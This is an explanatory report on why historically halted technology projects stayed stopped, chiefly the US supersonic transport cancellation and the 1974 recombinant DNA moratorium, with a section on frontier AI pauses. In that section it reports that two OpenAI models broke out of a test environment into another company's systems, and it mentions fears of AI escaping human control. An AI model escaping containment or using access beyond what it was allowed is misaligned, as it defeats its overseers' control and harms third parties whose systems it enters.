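# Historical technology projects halted midstream and what made the halts hold

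## What a midstream halt is, and what it means for one to hold

A midstream halt is a decision to stop work on a technology after people have put money and effort into it but before it is in regular use. Governments have halted work on aircraft, rockets and missiles, and scientists have halted their own experiments. In 1961 the United States gave up on a nuclear-powered bomber after some fifteen years of work, and no country has since put one into service. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with DNA, and lifted the request within a year, once they had agreed on safety rules. Other halts did not hold, because someone carried on in secret or a later decision reversed them.

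It is not obvious why some halts hold, because a half-finished project usually leaves behind engineers, contractors and officials who would like to revive it. Scholars have also given the question little attention. Koretsky and Stegmaier noted in *Technologies in Decline* (2023), a collection of studies on how technologies end, that research has dealt mostly with how new ones emerge. In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, Herzog and Parson (2016) compared twelve moratoria in diplomacy and science and found that no earlier study had drawn on more than two.

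### Halts, cancellations, pauses and moratoria

A halt is any decision that stops work already under way, whether temporarily or permanently. A cancellation is a halt with no planned end. A pause is a halt meant to end on a set date or when some condition is met. A moratorium is a pause that many separate groups observe, either because they agreed to it or because an authority ordered it.

SRM360, a website on proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, defines a moratorium as temporary and a ban as permanent, but Herzog and Parson found that the ETC Group, which opposes climate engineering, had used the two words interchangeably. In their account, whoever sets up a moratorium has to specify which activities it covers, who adopts it, who must obey it, and what will end it. It can end after a set time (such as ten years), after an outside event (such as a given rise in global temperature),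 or through a procedure (such as a majority vote at an annual meeting). The activities can then be permanently prohibited, resumed, or resumed under new controls.

Confusing halts with related decisions, such as never starting a project, also makes the historical record hard to read. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) surveys cases of "restraint", which he defines as indefinitely withholding from developing, or at least deploying, a technology. His cases include the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a 10-gigaton nuclear weapon, which never got past the planning stage, and nuclear-powered aircraft, on which engineers had worked for years. Both are forgone technologies, meaning that someone had a strong reason to pursue them but either did not do so or gave up. Only the aircraft was a halt. The difference matters because a project that never began has no workforce to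 disperse, test equipment to mothball or contractors lobbying for its return.

Banning the use of a finished technology differs from halting its development because the technology already has users. When the European Union began to phase out incandescent light bulbs in 2009, some people who liked the quality of the light stockpiled them. A midstream halt disappoints people who expected to use or sell the technology, but it doesn't take away anything they already use. Either decision can be made without the other, even within one industry. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers an international agreement under which artificial intelligence (AI) developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would stop research on more capable systems but could keep serving their existing models. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic suspended access to two finished models for several weeks to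 comply with US export controls, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. That order concerned access to existing products, not the building of new ones.

A slowdown also differs from a halt, because the teams stay together and the work continues, so there is nothing to restart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, but added that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published two months later, still urged a slowdown but called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. A slowdown lasts if the work stays slow, and the history of halted projects bears on that only indirectly.

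### What it means for a halt to hold

A halt holds if nobody resumes the stopped work for as long as the halt was meant to last. Any claim that a halt held is incomplete unless it specifies for how long, where, and against whom.

Whether a halt has held depends on how long it was meant to last. Two years is enough for a two-year pause, but not for a cancellation, which is meant to be permanent. Because a cancellation has no end date, the verdict on it is always provisional. Even one that has held for sixty years, which is a very good record, could still end next year. Koretsky and Stegmaier point out that decline is neither linear nor irreversible, and that strong interests can push an abandoned technology back onto the market, as has happened with coal power.

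Intentions can also be hard to establish, since the people behind a halt may want different things. Herzog and Parson describe moratoria whose supporters objected to an activity on principle and accepted a temporary stop only because they could not get a ban. Some hoped the stop would become permanent, as the moratorium on dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea did when it became a full prohibition. Others who back a moratorium want only enough time to study the risks. It is therefore safer to judge a halt by the terms of the decision than by any one party's hopes, although some terms are too vague to settle the matter.

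A halt can cover one laboratory, one company, one country or the whole world, and it can hold at one of these levels while failing at the next, so it means little to say that a halt held without saying where. Koretsky and Stegmaier's collection gives the example of the German company Siemens, which sold its nuclear division. Nuclear technology ended at Siemens, along with the managers, staff and supply chain that had supported it, but it continued elsewhere. Nuclear power was long past midstream by then, but the same distinction applies to unfinished projects.

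A tested halt is one that somebody with the means to resume the work tried to undo or get around. For example, a legislature might vote on restoring the money, a laboratory might look for another sponsor, or a foreign government might start its own program. An attempt by an enthusiast with no budget or equipment does not count as a test.

If nobody wanted to resume the work, the halt's duration is weak evidence that anything was holding it in place. But this explanation is easy to overuse. Maas warned that people looking back at an abandoned project tend to assume that it was never viable and that the state would have raced ahead if it had seen a chance. Sometimes they are right, but in other cases the record shows that treaty commitments, public pressure, worries about risk or bureaucratic infighting played a part. A very strong halt may also go untested because nobody thinks an attempt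 to break it is worth making, which can look like indifference from the outside. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what potential challengers wanted and what they thought they could get.

### Two hard examples

The DNA moratorium shows that a halt can hold even if the work later resumes. Scientists stopped some experiments, worked out safety precautions and then resumed. By the definition above, the halt held because its organizers meant it to last until they had a way to manage the risk. Judging it only by whether the technology exists today would wrongly classify it as a collapse. Herzog and Parson treat it as highly effective for the same reason. Work on risk assessment and controls moved quickly during the moratorium and won enough support for a partial resumption, though some scientists dissented. The case doesn't show whether the same scientists would have paused their experiments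 for ten years.

A national cancellation is harder to judge when foreign rivals continue their own projects. The US Congress ended funding for an American supersonic airliner in 1971. Britain and France carried on with theirs, the Concorde, which flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, and the Soviet Union also built one. The American halt held in the United States, but Congress had no power to stop the foreign projects. Whether that counts as success depends on what a person wanted, since the halt fully satisfied taxpayers who objected to the expense but did much less for people who thought no such aircraft should fly anywhere.

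### Authority, cost and rivalry

Three explanations for why halts hold come up again and again. They are not exclusive, and most of the cases involve more than one.

Authority is the power to stop the work, which can come from law, control of money, or standing among the people doing it. Herzog and Parson observe that a group that adopts a moratorium for itself often has only persuasion to enforce it, whereas an outside body may be able to use funds, incentives or binding rules. On this explanation, a halt holds because whoever ordered it can keep refusing to let the work resume and can enforce that refusal.

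The cost explanation is that the work stays stopped because resuming it is not worth the money and effort. This depends partly on whether there is a substitute, meaning a different technology that does the halted project's job well enough. Long-range missiles, for instance, could do much of what the Air Force wanted from a nuclear-powered bomber. It also depends on the restart cost, meaning the money, time, staff and equipment needed to resume. Restart costs often rise as engineers find other jobs, suppliers close production lines, and test sites decay, so a halt may become more secure each year without anyone defending it.

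A halted project can, however, become easier to restart as the halt ages. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause work on the most advanced AI in 2035 and restart in 2040. Computing power would keep growing during such a pause even if both countries complied, so a secret program could catch up with the frozen state of the art faster in the later years than at the start, although the distance to cover would be the same.

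Rivalry is the presence of another state, firm or laboratory able to pursue the same technology. It gives the side that stopped a reason to start again, and gives opponents of a halt their most familiar argument, that stopping only leaves the technology to someone less careful. The reason to restart disappears if the rival fails, loses interest or agrees to stop too. Herzog and Parson note that even a voluntary moratorium can help, because it coordinates choices that no participant would make alone.

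The reason a project stops can differ from the reason it stays stopped. A legislature may cancel a project in a budget dispute, and the project may then stay cancelled for decades because a substitute has arrived. The vote explains when the project stopped but very little about why the halt held.

### The main cases

In order of the date of the halt:

- Nuclear-powered aircraft (United States): work from 1946, cancellation in March 1961.
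- Nuclear ramjet, a reactor-driven engine for a cruise missile (United States): work from 1957, cancellation in July 1964.
- Supersonic transport, a faster-than-sound airliner (United States): program from 1963, cancellation in March 1971.
- Nuclear rocket, a reactor-driven engine for spaceflight (United States): work from 1955, cancellation in January 1973.
- Recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms (international): moratorium from July 1974 to February 1975.
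- Gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous (United States): funding pause from October 2014 to December 2017.

### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. General-purpose models can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing computer code or answering scientific questions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, not by a set threshold of size or computing power, so it moves as the technology does. People ask whether this work could be halted because they fear that AI systems will be misused or will escape human control, particularly once they do much of the work of designing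 their own successors. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Within days, Nolan reported, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development, though they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Others want governments to be able to go further. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, set out what a worldwide halt would require, chiefly control over advanced computer chips, and argued that its design should allow for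 reversal once safety is assured. *The Closing Window* (2026) focuses on keeping major governments able to impose restrictions if they come to judge the risks unacceptable. Frontier AI fits the definition of midstream awkwardly in one respect, because hundreds of millions of people already use its products. A midstream halt would stop the next models, on which companies have spent money but which nobody yet uses.

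## Control of public money and the US supersonic transport

The US supersonic transport, or SST, was a planned airliner that would carry nearly 300 passengers at about 1,800 miles per hour. The federal government had spent close to a billion dollars on it by March 1971, when both houses of Congress voted to stop funding it. Congress did not outlaw the aircraft, so Boeing, which was preparing two prototypes, could have continued at its own expense or found other backers, but it did neither. No American company has put a supersonic airliner into service since.

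### Why the airliner depended on federal money

Earlier American jetliners had drawn on military work. Bell (1974), in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, describes how Boeing applied its experience with bombers to the 707 airliner and proved many refinements first in an Air Force tanker. The supersonic transport (SST) had no military sponsor. The Eisenhower administration had cut back the B-70, the supersonic bomber most likely to supply the technology, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara refused to contribute Pentagon money because he expected the military to have no use for the airliner. Most airlines were also reluctant, because they had only begun to profit from their first jets in 1962 and did not want a new aircraft to make those obsolete.

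Foreign competition led the US government to back a supersonic transport. Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build the Concorde together, and Najeeb Halaby, head of the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA, later the Federal Aviation Administration), lobbied for an American program mainly by citing the threat from Concorde. According to Horwitch, Halaby warned President Kennedy that a successful Concorde could eliminate more than 50,000 American jobs and that a president might one day have to fly in a foreign aircraft. On June 4, 1963, Pan American World Airways reserved six Concordes. Kennedy announced the American program the next day.

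Kennedy's terms were that the government would pay no more than $750 million, manufacturers would cover a quarter of the development cost, and the program would stop if the aircraft did not look commercially viable. The manufacturers objected to their share. Two financial advisers, Eugene Black and Stanley Osborne, recommended that the government pay 90 percent, and the Johnson administration agreed. That kept the companies in the program, but it left them with little of their own money at stake and made the program depend almost entirely on Congress for funding.

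### How annual appropriations work

A federal agency can spend only what Congress has appropriated, meaning granted by law for a stated purpose. Most appropriations last one fiscal year, which in this period began in July. The House and the Senate each vote on a spending bill, a conference committee from the two chambers agrees on a single text, and both chambers must then approve it. If they miss the deadline, they can pass a continuing resolution, which lets agencies keep spending at a set rate for a few weeks or months.

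Supporters of a ten-year project therefore have to win every year, while its opponents can lose repeatedly and come back. Bell's account of the earlier votes and the roll calls in the database Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 15* and its companion pages show how long the SST's opponents kept trying:

| Date | Chamber | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | House | Cut nearly all of $60 million | 70 | 125 |
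| August 1966 | Senate | Cut $280 million to $80 million | 31 | 58 |
| July 1967 | House | Delete the year's money | 30 | 89 |
| October 1967 | Senate | Cut $142 million to $1 million | 19 | 54 |
| November 1969 | House | Delete $96 million | 64 | 126 |
| December 1969 | Senate | Delete all funds | 22 | 58 |
| May 1970 | House | Delete $290 million | 86 | 102 |
| December 1970 | Senate | Delete $290 million | 52 | 41 |
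| March 1971 | House | Delete further funding | 215 | 204 |
| March 1971 | Senate | Refuse to restore it | 51 | 46 |
| May 1971 | Senate | Block a revival | 58 | 37 |

This kind of control works only on projects that need public money, and the leading AI companies mostly do not need it because they have private investors. It can also be clumsy. By 1970 the SST was one item in the bill that funded the whole Department of Transportation, so a chamber that held out against the airliner also put the department's other work at risk.

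### Boeing's redesign and the sonic boom

Boeing won the design competition at the end of 1966 with a wing that would pivot in flight, spreading wide for lift at takeoff and landing and sweeping back for supersonic speed. But the pivots and the structure around them were heavy, and by 1967 the estimated weight of the aircraft had grown from 450,000 to 675,000 pounds, according to HistoryNet. Boeing gave up the pivoting wing in 1968 and in January 1969 proposed a fixed wing much like the one in Lockheed's losing entry. The target for the prototypes slipped to 1972. The Concorde and its Soviet counterpart, the Tu-144, were both flying by mid-1969.

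For a while the redesign protected the program in Congress, because Boeing needed little money while it was still designing the aircraft. Congress took back $30 million in 1968. Representative Sidney Yates of Illinois argued that the change of wing was a natural point to stop, but few colleagues agreed. When Boeing was ready to build, the funding request for fiscal 1971 jumped to nearly $290 million. It reached Congress in an election year, when the Vietnam War was straining the budget and the first Earth Day was drawing attention to the aircraft's side effects.

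The most obvious of these was the sonic boom. Air cannot move smoothly out of the way of an aircraft flying faster than sound, so shock waves form and trail behind it in a cone, which people on the ground hear as a bang. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it flies supersonically, and larger, heavier aircraft produce stronger booms.

In 1964 the government tested how much the public would tolerate sonic booms by flying military jets over Oklahoma City faster than sound. The jets flew every daylight hour for about five months, making 1,254 flights. Residents made 15,452 complaints and filed 4,901 damage claims, on which the government had paid $123,070 by November 1969. When the flights ended, the *Oklahoma City Times* ran the headline "Silence is deafening." Bell points out that the test was, if anything, mild, since residents knew when to expect the booms and the fighters made weaker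 ones than a large airliner would.

Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, treats sonic booms as the key to the opposition's victory. In this account, Bo Lundberg began the campaign largely alone, the Harvard physicist William Shurcliff and a citizens' league took it over around 1966, and a national coalition directed it in 1970 and 1971. By then opponents were also citing airport noise and damage to the upper atmosphere, though nobody could settle the dispute over ozone without flying a fleet. James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist, told a House committee in March 1971 that large-scale SST traffic might thin the ozone layer enough to cause 10,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. William Kellogg of the National Center for Atmospheric Research replied that the loss of ozone would be about what a person experiences in moving from Washington to Boulder, Colorado, a mile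 higher.

Supporters answered that two prototypes could not hurt anyone. In a statement welcoming a House vote for the funds, Nixon pledged not to commit the aircraft to production until all environmental concerns had been satisfied. The pledge conflicted with the financial case for the program. The government was to recover its money through royalties on production aircraft, so it could not count on being repaid if the program might stop after the prototypes.

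Two reviews by Nixon's own advisers had already come out against the program in 1969. One, led by the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended ending government support and estimated that preparing the aircraft for production could cost $3 billion to $5 billion on top of the cost of the prototypes. The administration refused to give the Garwin report to members of Congress and released it only after a lawsuit, in August 1971, five months after the decisive votes.

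### The votes of 1970 and 1971

On December 3, 1970, the Senate voted 52 to 41 to delete funding for the SST, the program's first defeat in a decade, but work continued. The House still supported the airliner, and the conference committee settled on $210 million. Senate opponents then filibustered the bill, and two attempts to cut off debate failed. But Congress was due to expire on January 3, and without an agreement the entire Department of Transportation would have run out of money. The two sides compromised on a continuing resolution that funded the airliner until the end of March, at a rate of $210 million a year, and promised a separate vote on its future.

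That separation removed the airliner's best protection, because members could now oppose it without closing a department. On March 18, 1971, the House voted 217 to 204, and then 215 to 204 on a second roll call, for an amendment by Yates to strike the money. The amendment removed $134 million meant for the prototypes, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971). On March 24 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring it. The resulting law, reproduced in the Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023), let the department's projects continue except those financed under "Civil Supersonic Aircraft Development." It also barred spending the resolution's money on commercial production of a supersonic airliner.

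Supporters had pointed to the airlines' interest, and 26 airlines still held orders for 122 aircraft. These orders were weaker evidence of demand than they looked, because Pan American and Trans World Airlines had reserved their first places in 1963 for $100,000 an aircraft, about a quarter of one percent of the nearly $40 million that each was expected to cost by 1971. Even if every order had become a sale, the total would have fallen far short of the 300 sales at which supporters expected the government to recover its investment.

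Supporters also argued that stopping would waste what had already been spent. The economist Paul Samuelson told senators that if $800 million already wasted was a reason to continue, $1.8 billion would soon be an even better one, and he advised them to cut their losses.

### The revival attempt of May 1971

Within two months, the House voted to reverse the halt. A supplementary spending bill contained about $85 million to close the program down. On May 12 the House accepted a motion by Representative Edward Boland of Massachusetts, who had led the SST's supporters there, to spend the money on continuing development instead. Some members who had voted against the airliner in March changed sides again. One of them, John Myers of Indiana, cited the balance of payments and competition from the Concorde.

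This meets every part of the definition of a tested halt. The challengers had a House majority, White House support and money already in the bill. The project had been halted only seven weeks earlier, so much of what Boeing and General Electric, the engine maker, had built up could still be recovered.

The attempt needed the Senate's agreement and failed on May 19, when the Senate struck out the development money by 58 to 37, a majority of 21, up from five in March. HistoryNet gives the vote as 58 to 39 and the sum as $83.5 million, but the roll-call record on Voteview has 58 to 37 and $85.3 million, and a Reuters report in The Press, *S.S.T. Vote* (1971), gives the same vote count. The Senate then voted 92 to 3 to make termination payments to the manufacturers and to the airlines that had invested in the aircraft. The House at first held to its position but soon accepted the Senate's, and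 in July it voted 307 to 99 for a further measure on termination funds. The payments made the decision easier to accept because companies that had expected a contract got a settlement instead.

Both the House and the Senate had to agree to remove the airliner from the budget or to restore it. In December it was part of the current budget, so the Senate majority against it could not stop the program alone. By May it had been removed, and the same majority was enough to prevent its supporters from bringing it back.

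Later Congresses could still have revived the SST, much as one president cancelled the B-1 bomber and the next brought it back. But the incentive to do so soon faded. Fuel prices rose, and Boeing's 747, which was slower but could carry about 400 people, gave airlines a cheaper way to move passengers. Halaby, who had done much to start the program, eventually concluded that an American SST would have been a financial disaster for the manufacturer, the government and the airlines. The Senate's refusal stopped the program in the spring of 1971, but the aircraft's poor economics did more to keep it from being revived in the decades that followed.

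### Why members of Congress turned against it

Participants disagreed about what had defeated the airliner. In early 1974 Bell wrote to 395 current and former members of Congress and received 114 usable replies. Supporters of the airliner tended to blame environmentalists, and many opponents credited them. But the members who had decided the outcome by switching from support to opposition mostly said that the aircraft cost too much or that the money should go elsewhere first. Several of them still hoped that someone would build it.

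Only 19 of the 51 switchers in this group gave usable answers. They were recalling their votes three years later, during an energy crisis that made a fuel-hungry aircraft look worse. As a partial check on their memories, Bell had the statements of switchers who did not reply but had spoken during the debates, all of whom had given economic reasons at the time. The finding is therefore more reliable than the response rate suggests, though members of Congress may find it easier to justify a switch by citing the budget than by admitting they changed their minds about ozone.

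The economic and environmental objections were also hard to separate. If the boom kept the aircraft from flying supersonically over land, airlines could use its speed only on ocean routes and would need fewer aircraft. In 1970 the Joint Economic Committee, a panel of senators and representatives, heard both kinds of evidence. Russell Train, who chaired the president's Council on Environmental Quality, told it about possible harm to the ozone layer, and a British editor described how the Concorde had become too expensive to make commercial sense. Bell concludes that neither the economic nor the environmental opponents could have won alone. Soon after the vote, the editor of the Sierra Club's bulletin came close to the same view, writing that cost and priorities had mattered most but that the SST could not have been stopped without the environmental campaign. This view is more credible because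 the Sierra Club, as an environmental group, had reason to claim more of the credit.

*Advice and Dissent*, which has a chapter on scientists' influence on the airliner debate, attributes the halt to a widespread public impression that taxpayers were financing an "economic white elephant" that would also be a nuisance. That impression helps to explain why opposition spread beyond the people who lived near airports or worried about the stratosphere.

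Some members of Congress had reason to oppose the SST even if they admired it, because they thought other national needs came first. Senator George Aiken of Vermont wanted better transport between Vermont and the rest of the country first, and the Senate majority leader, Mike Mansfield, thought the Vietnam War had left too little money for such projects. Job losses in aerospace were an argument for the program, and labor leaders campaigned for it. The number of scientists and engineers in the industry fell from 235,000 in 1968 to 145,000 four years later, according to *The Space Shuttle Decision*. But Boeing had only 4,800 SST jobs in Seattle at the end of 1970. It had cut its workforce there by some 46,000 in two years, mostly because airlines were buying fewer of its other aircraft.

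The program died because of a change in the House. In the Senate, the airliner gained five votes between December and March, and its opponents lost one. Weak presidential influence therefore does not explain the timing very well, although Time's *How the SST Died* interpreted the defeat as a rebuke to Nixon, who lost 17 Republican senators and almost half of the Republicans in the House. The day before the Senate vote, Nixon spent at least 15 minutes urging party leaders to save the program, as Senator Hugh Scott told reporters at the White House's *Press Conference of Senator Hugh Scott and Congressman Gerald R. Ford* (1971).

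A new voting procedure may be one reason for that change. Until 1971 the House decided many amendments by counting members as they filed past, without recording their names. Yates lost such a count in May 1970 by 86 to 102. The March 1971 vote was recorded under a new rule, and 421 members took part instead of 188. Members could no longer quietly support the airliner while telling voters that they had doubts. This can't be the whole explanation, because the House had already refused to accept the Senate's position in a December 1970 roll call, by 213 to 174. Some members changed their minds over the winter, and others had left Congress.

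### What the rivals won

The supporters' most durable argument was that foreigners would take the market. Nixon said in 1969 that the supersonic transport would be built and that the only question was by whom. William Magruder, who directed the program, claimed that a successful European family of aircraft led by the Concorde would cut the American share of the jet market outside the communist countries by 15 percentage points. Opponents replied that this would still leave the United States with 69 percent, and that nobody knew whether the Concorde would succeed.

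Virtually every airline except Air France and British Airways rejected the Concorde as a money-loser. The Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year, in 1977 and 1978. Fuel was a large part of the problem. According to figures Bell quotes, the Concorde burned 0.58 pounds of fuel per passenger-mile, against 0.09 pounds for a full 747. The race that Halaby had warned of was real, but winning it was not worth much. Members of Congress who voted to let the Europeans go ahead avoided a loss, though they could not have been sure of that in 1971.

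Britain and France had the same evidence but kept going. Mary Goldring, business editor of *The Economist*, told the Joint Economic Committee that Britain would have left years earlier if cost had been the only consideration. It stayed because of the difficulty of escaping an international treaty, the loss of face and 60,000 jobs. The 1962 agreement had no exit clause, and a partner that withdrew risked a large claim in the International Court. Britain grew more worried about spending as costs rose to about five times the first estimate, but France wanted the aircraft for prestige and industrial development and had no interest in cancelling. Stopping the program required the consent of both governments, whereas the American program needed a new majority every year to continue.

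### The ban on supersonic flight over land

Sonic booms remained a political issue after the program ended. In 1973 the FAA prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States, to protect people and property on the ground. The rule also covered foreign aircraft, so the Concorde could not use its speed between New York and Los Angeles, and one of the world's largest air travel markets became far less useful to it. American policy therefore contributed to the Concorde's commercial failure, which does not reflect the technology alone.

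The ban is now close to ending. In 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14304 told the FAA to repeal it, and on July 2, 2026, the agency proposed a rule to do so (DLA Piper, *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States*, 2026). The rule would replace the ban with an interim noise standard (FAA, 2026). An operator would have to show that the boom's pressure at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot (Holland & Knight, 2026). In 1963 the FAA was willing to let the American SST produce 1.5 pounds per square foot while cruising, nearly fourteen times as much. The case for the new limit rests partly on manufacturers' statements that an aircraft can fly somewhat above the speed of sound without its boom reaching the ground.

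Repeal would open overland routes to private companies without reviving the federal program that Congress ended. The public comment period closed on August 17, 2026, and the prohibition was still in force later that month. Flying a civil aircraft faster than sound over the country still required a special authorization, which was available only for certain purposes, such as research and testing. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) reports that a bill on supersonic flight was also before Congress and that the executive order requires final noise standards by June 2027.

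## Voluntary agreement and the recombinant DNA moratorium

The biologists who called for a halt to certain genetic experiments in July 1974 had no legal power over other laboratories, so they could only stop their own work and ask colleagues to do the same. Congress, by contrast, had stopped the supersonic transport by refusing to fund it. By the organizers' account, laboratories around the world complied for seven months, until scientists meeting in California agreed on precautions for resuming most of the work. The halt's authority came from the organizers' professional standing, though public agencies soon added some authority of their own.

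### How scientists recombine DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, such as a frog and a bacterium. They first cut the DNA from each source with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs. In 1972 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, and Ronald Davis, a professor there, showed that a restriction enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends. Any two pieces of DNA cut with EcoRI have matching ends, so they stick together even if they come from unrelated species. A second enzyme then seals the join.

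The next step is to get a living cell to copy the new molecule. Many bacteria carry plasmids, small rings of DNA separate from the chromosome, and copy them as they multiply. If a scientist splices a foreign gene into a plasmid and puts the plasmid into a bacterium, the bacterium's descendants carry the gene too. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) did this in 1973 with antibiotic-resistance genes, using *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a common laboratory bacterium. Later that year they and John Morrow, another Stanford student, did it with frog DNA. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, credits the frog experiment with raising fears about safety and hopes that bacteria could manufacture drugs.

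### The experiment that Berg postponed

The alarm had begun two years earlier, over a planned experiment that nobody carried out. Mertz worked in the laboratory of Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. They planned to splice SV40 genes into a plasmid and grow them in *E. coli* to get a supply of the genes for studying how tumors start. In June 1971 Mertz described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, pointed out that *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, so bacteria carrying tumor-virus genes might escape and spread from person to person.

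Pollack telephoned Berg on June 28 and urged him to stop. Berg was indignant and at first saw no real danger, but after consulting other scientists he postponed the experiment that autumn. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg never planned to put the virus genes into bacteria. That account is hard to reconcile with Mertz's recollections, which Yi quotes, or with Pollack's. Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, add that Pollack and a colleague drafted a public warning to two journals but never sent it.

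SV40 had already contaminated some early polio vaccine, although by 1973 the available data showed no change in cancer rates among the several million people who had received it. When Berg had his laboratory staff tested, all had antibodies to the virus. None had fallen ill, but the result showed that people who worked with SV40 did not reliably keep it out of their bodies.

Berg's restraint applied only to his own laboratory. After Cohen and Boyer simplified the technique, other scientists began asking for plasmids, and according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of them were planning the same tumor-virus experiment that Berg had given up. In June 1973, participants at a conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who met six other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. They decided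 to call for a pause at once instead of waiting for a study.

### What the Berg letter covered

The result was a one-page letter in *Science* on July 26, 1974, now usually called the Berg letter. In it Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- Type 1: making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. This included plasmids with new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics.
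- Type 2: joining DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

The signers were more lenient about joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, as in the frog experiment. They wanted scientists to weigh such plans carefully but did not ask anyone to stop. Their concern was that animal cells often contain sequences resembling those of tumor viruses. They did not restrict the rest of molecular biology, including research on SV40 that did not involve splicing it into other DNA, so a laboratory could comply and still have plenty to do.

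The Berg letter also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee to evaluate the hazards and write guidelines. The pause was to last until scientists had tried to assess the dangers and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". The condition was vague, but the signers also called for an international meeting early in 1975, which gave everyone a date to wait for. They admitted they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risks.

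### Why scientists went along with it

Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA work in 1974, and the people who ran them met often. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, found that the signers of the moratorium letter had shared its contents in person before it was published. Daniel Nathans presented the recommendations at a workshop in Belgium in May, where the audience generally agreed with them, and David Baltimore presented them at Cold Spring Harbor soon afterward. Many of the scientists most affected thus heard about the pause from a colleague they respected and had time to raise objections.

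The signers were also giving something up. Baltimore set aside polio studies that used the new technique. Cohen and Boyer, who had the most to lose from limits on plasmids, had not been at the April meeting. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) cites a history according to which Cohen worried that a group without plasmid specialists would single out his field. He threatened to publish his own letter, so Berg invited him to sign. Boyer signed as well. Their signatures made it harder for other scientists to dismiss the request as an attempt to hold back competitors. Both men also supplied key materials, since Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI and Cohen had isolated the plasmid used in the first cloning experiments. Most of the signers could stop the work themselves, unlike the AI company employees who asked the US government in 2026 to support tools for slowing development.

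Public funders added weight to the request. The NIH supported much of the field in the United States and some of the leading laboratories in Europe, and the signers asked its director to take an interest. The Academy's president insisted that the letter not look like private correspondence, and it went out with the endorsement of an Academy body. In France, the state research agency imposed a similar moratorium when it reviewed grants that summer, so the pause was not purely voluntary for laboratories that depended on those grants. Britain set up an expert committee the day after the letter appeared in *Science*.

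Rivalry could have undone the moratorium. Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zurich, later recalled a suspicion among Europeans that the Americans would keep exploiting their early results while everyone else waited. The pause was short, which limited what anyone could gain that way. Berg also gave Europeans a part in deciding how the pause would end. He recruited Sydney Brenner of Cambridge to help organize the conference, and the European Molecular Biology Organization helped pay for European scientists to attend.

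### The evidence that they complied

Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the moratorium was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine uses the same words. Both had organized the conference that ended the pause, so they knew the field well but had a stake in the matter. Nobody inspected laboratories or required scientists to report what they were doing.

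In August 1974 Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop Type 1 experiments already under way and not to begin any Type 2 experiments. The French grant reviews are also evidence that the moratorium held, because they did not depend on anyone's good intentions. Publication was another check, since scientists earned credit by publishing their experiments and would have exposed themselves by reporting a forbidden one.

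A scientist could, however, have done the work quietly and published it after the pause. An episode at UCSF in 1977, which broke the NIH's later guidelines rather than the moratorium, shows how hard this would have been to detect. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher there, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified for use, apparently without knowing that certification was a separate step. The group kept working with the clones for some weeks after discovering the mistake, and eventually destroyed them. It then published an account of the experiment that named a different, certified plasmid. Yi reports that this account later raised suspicions, because the scientists would have had to finish the work within three weeks of the certification.

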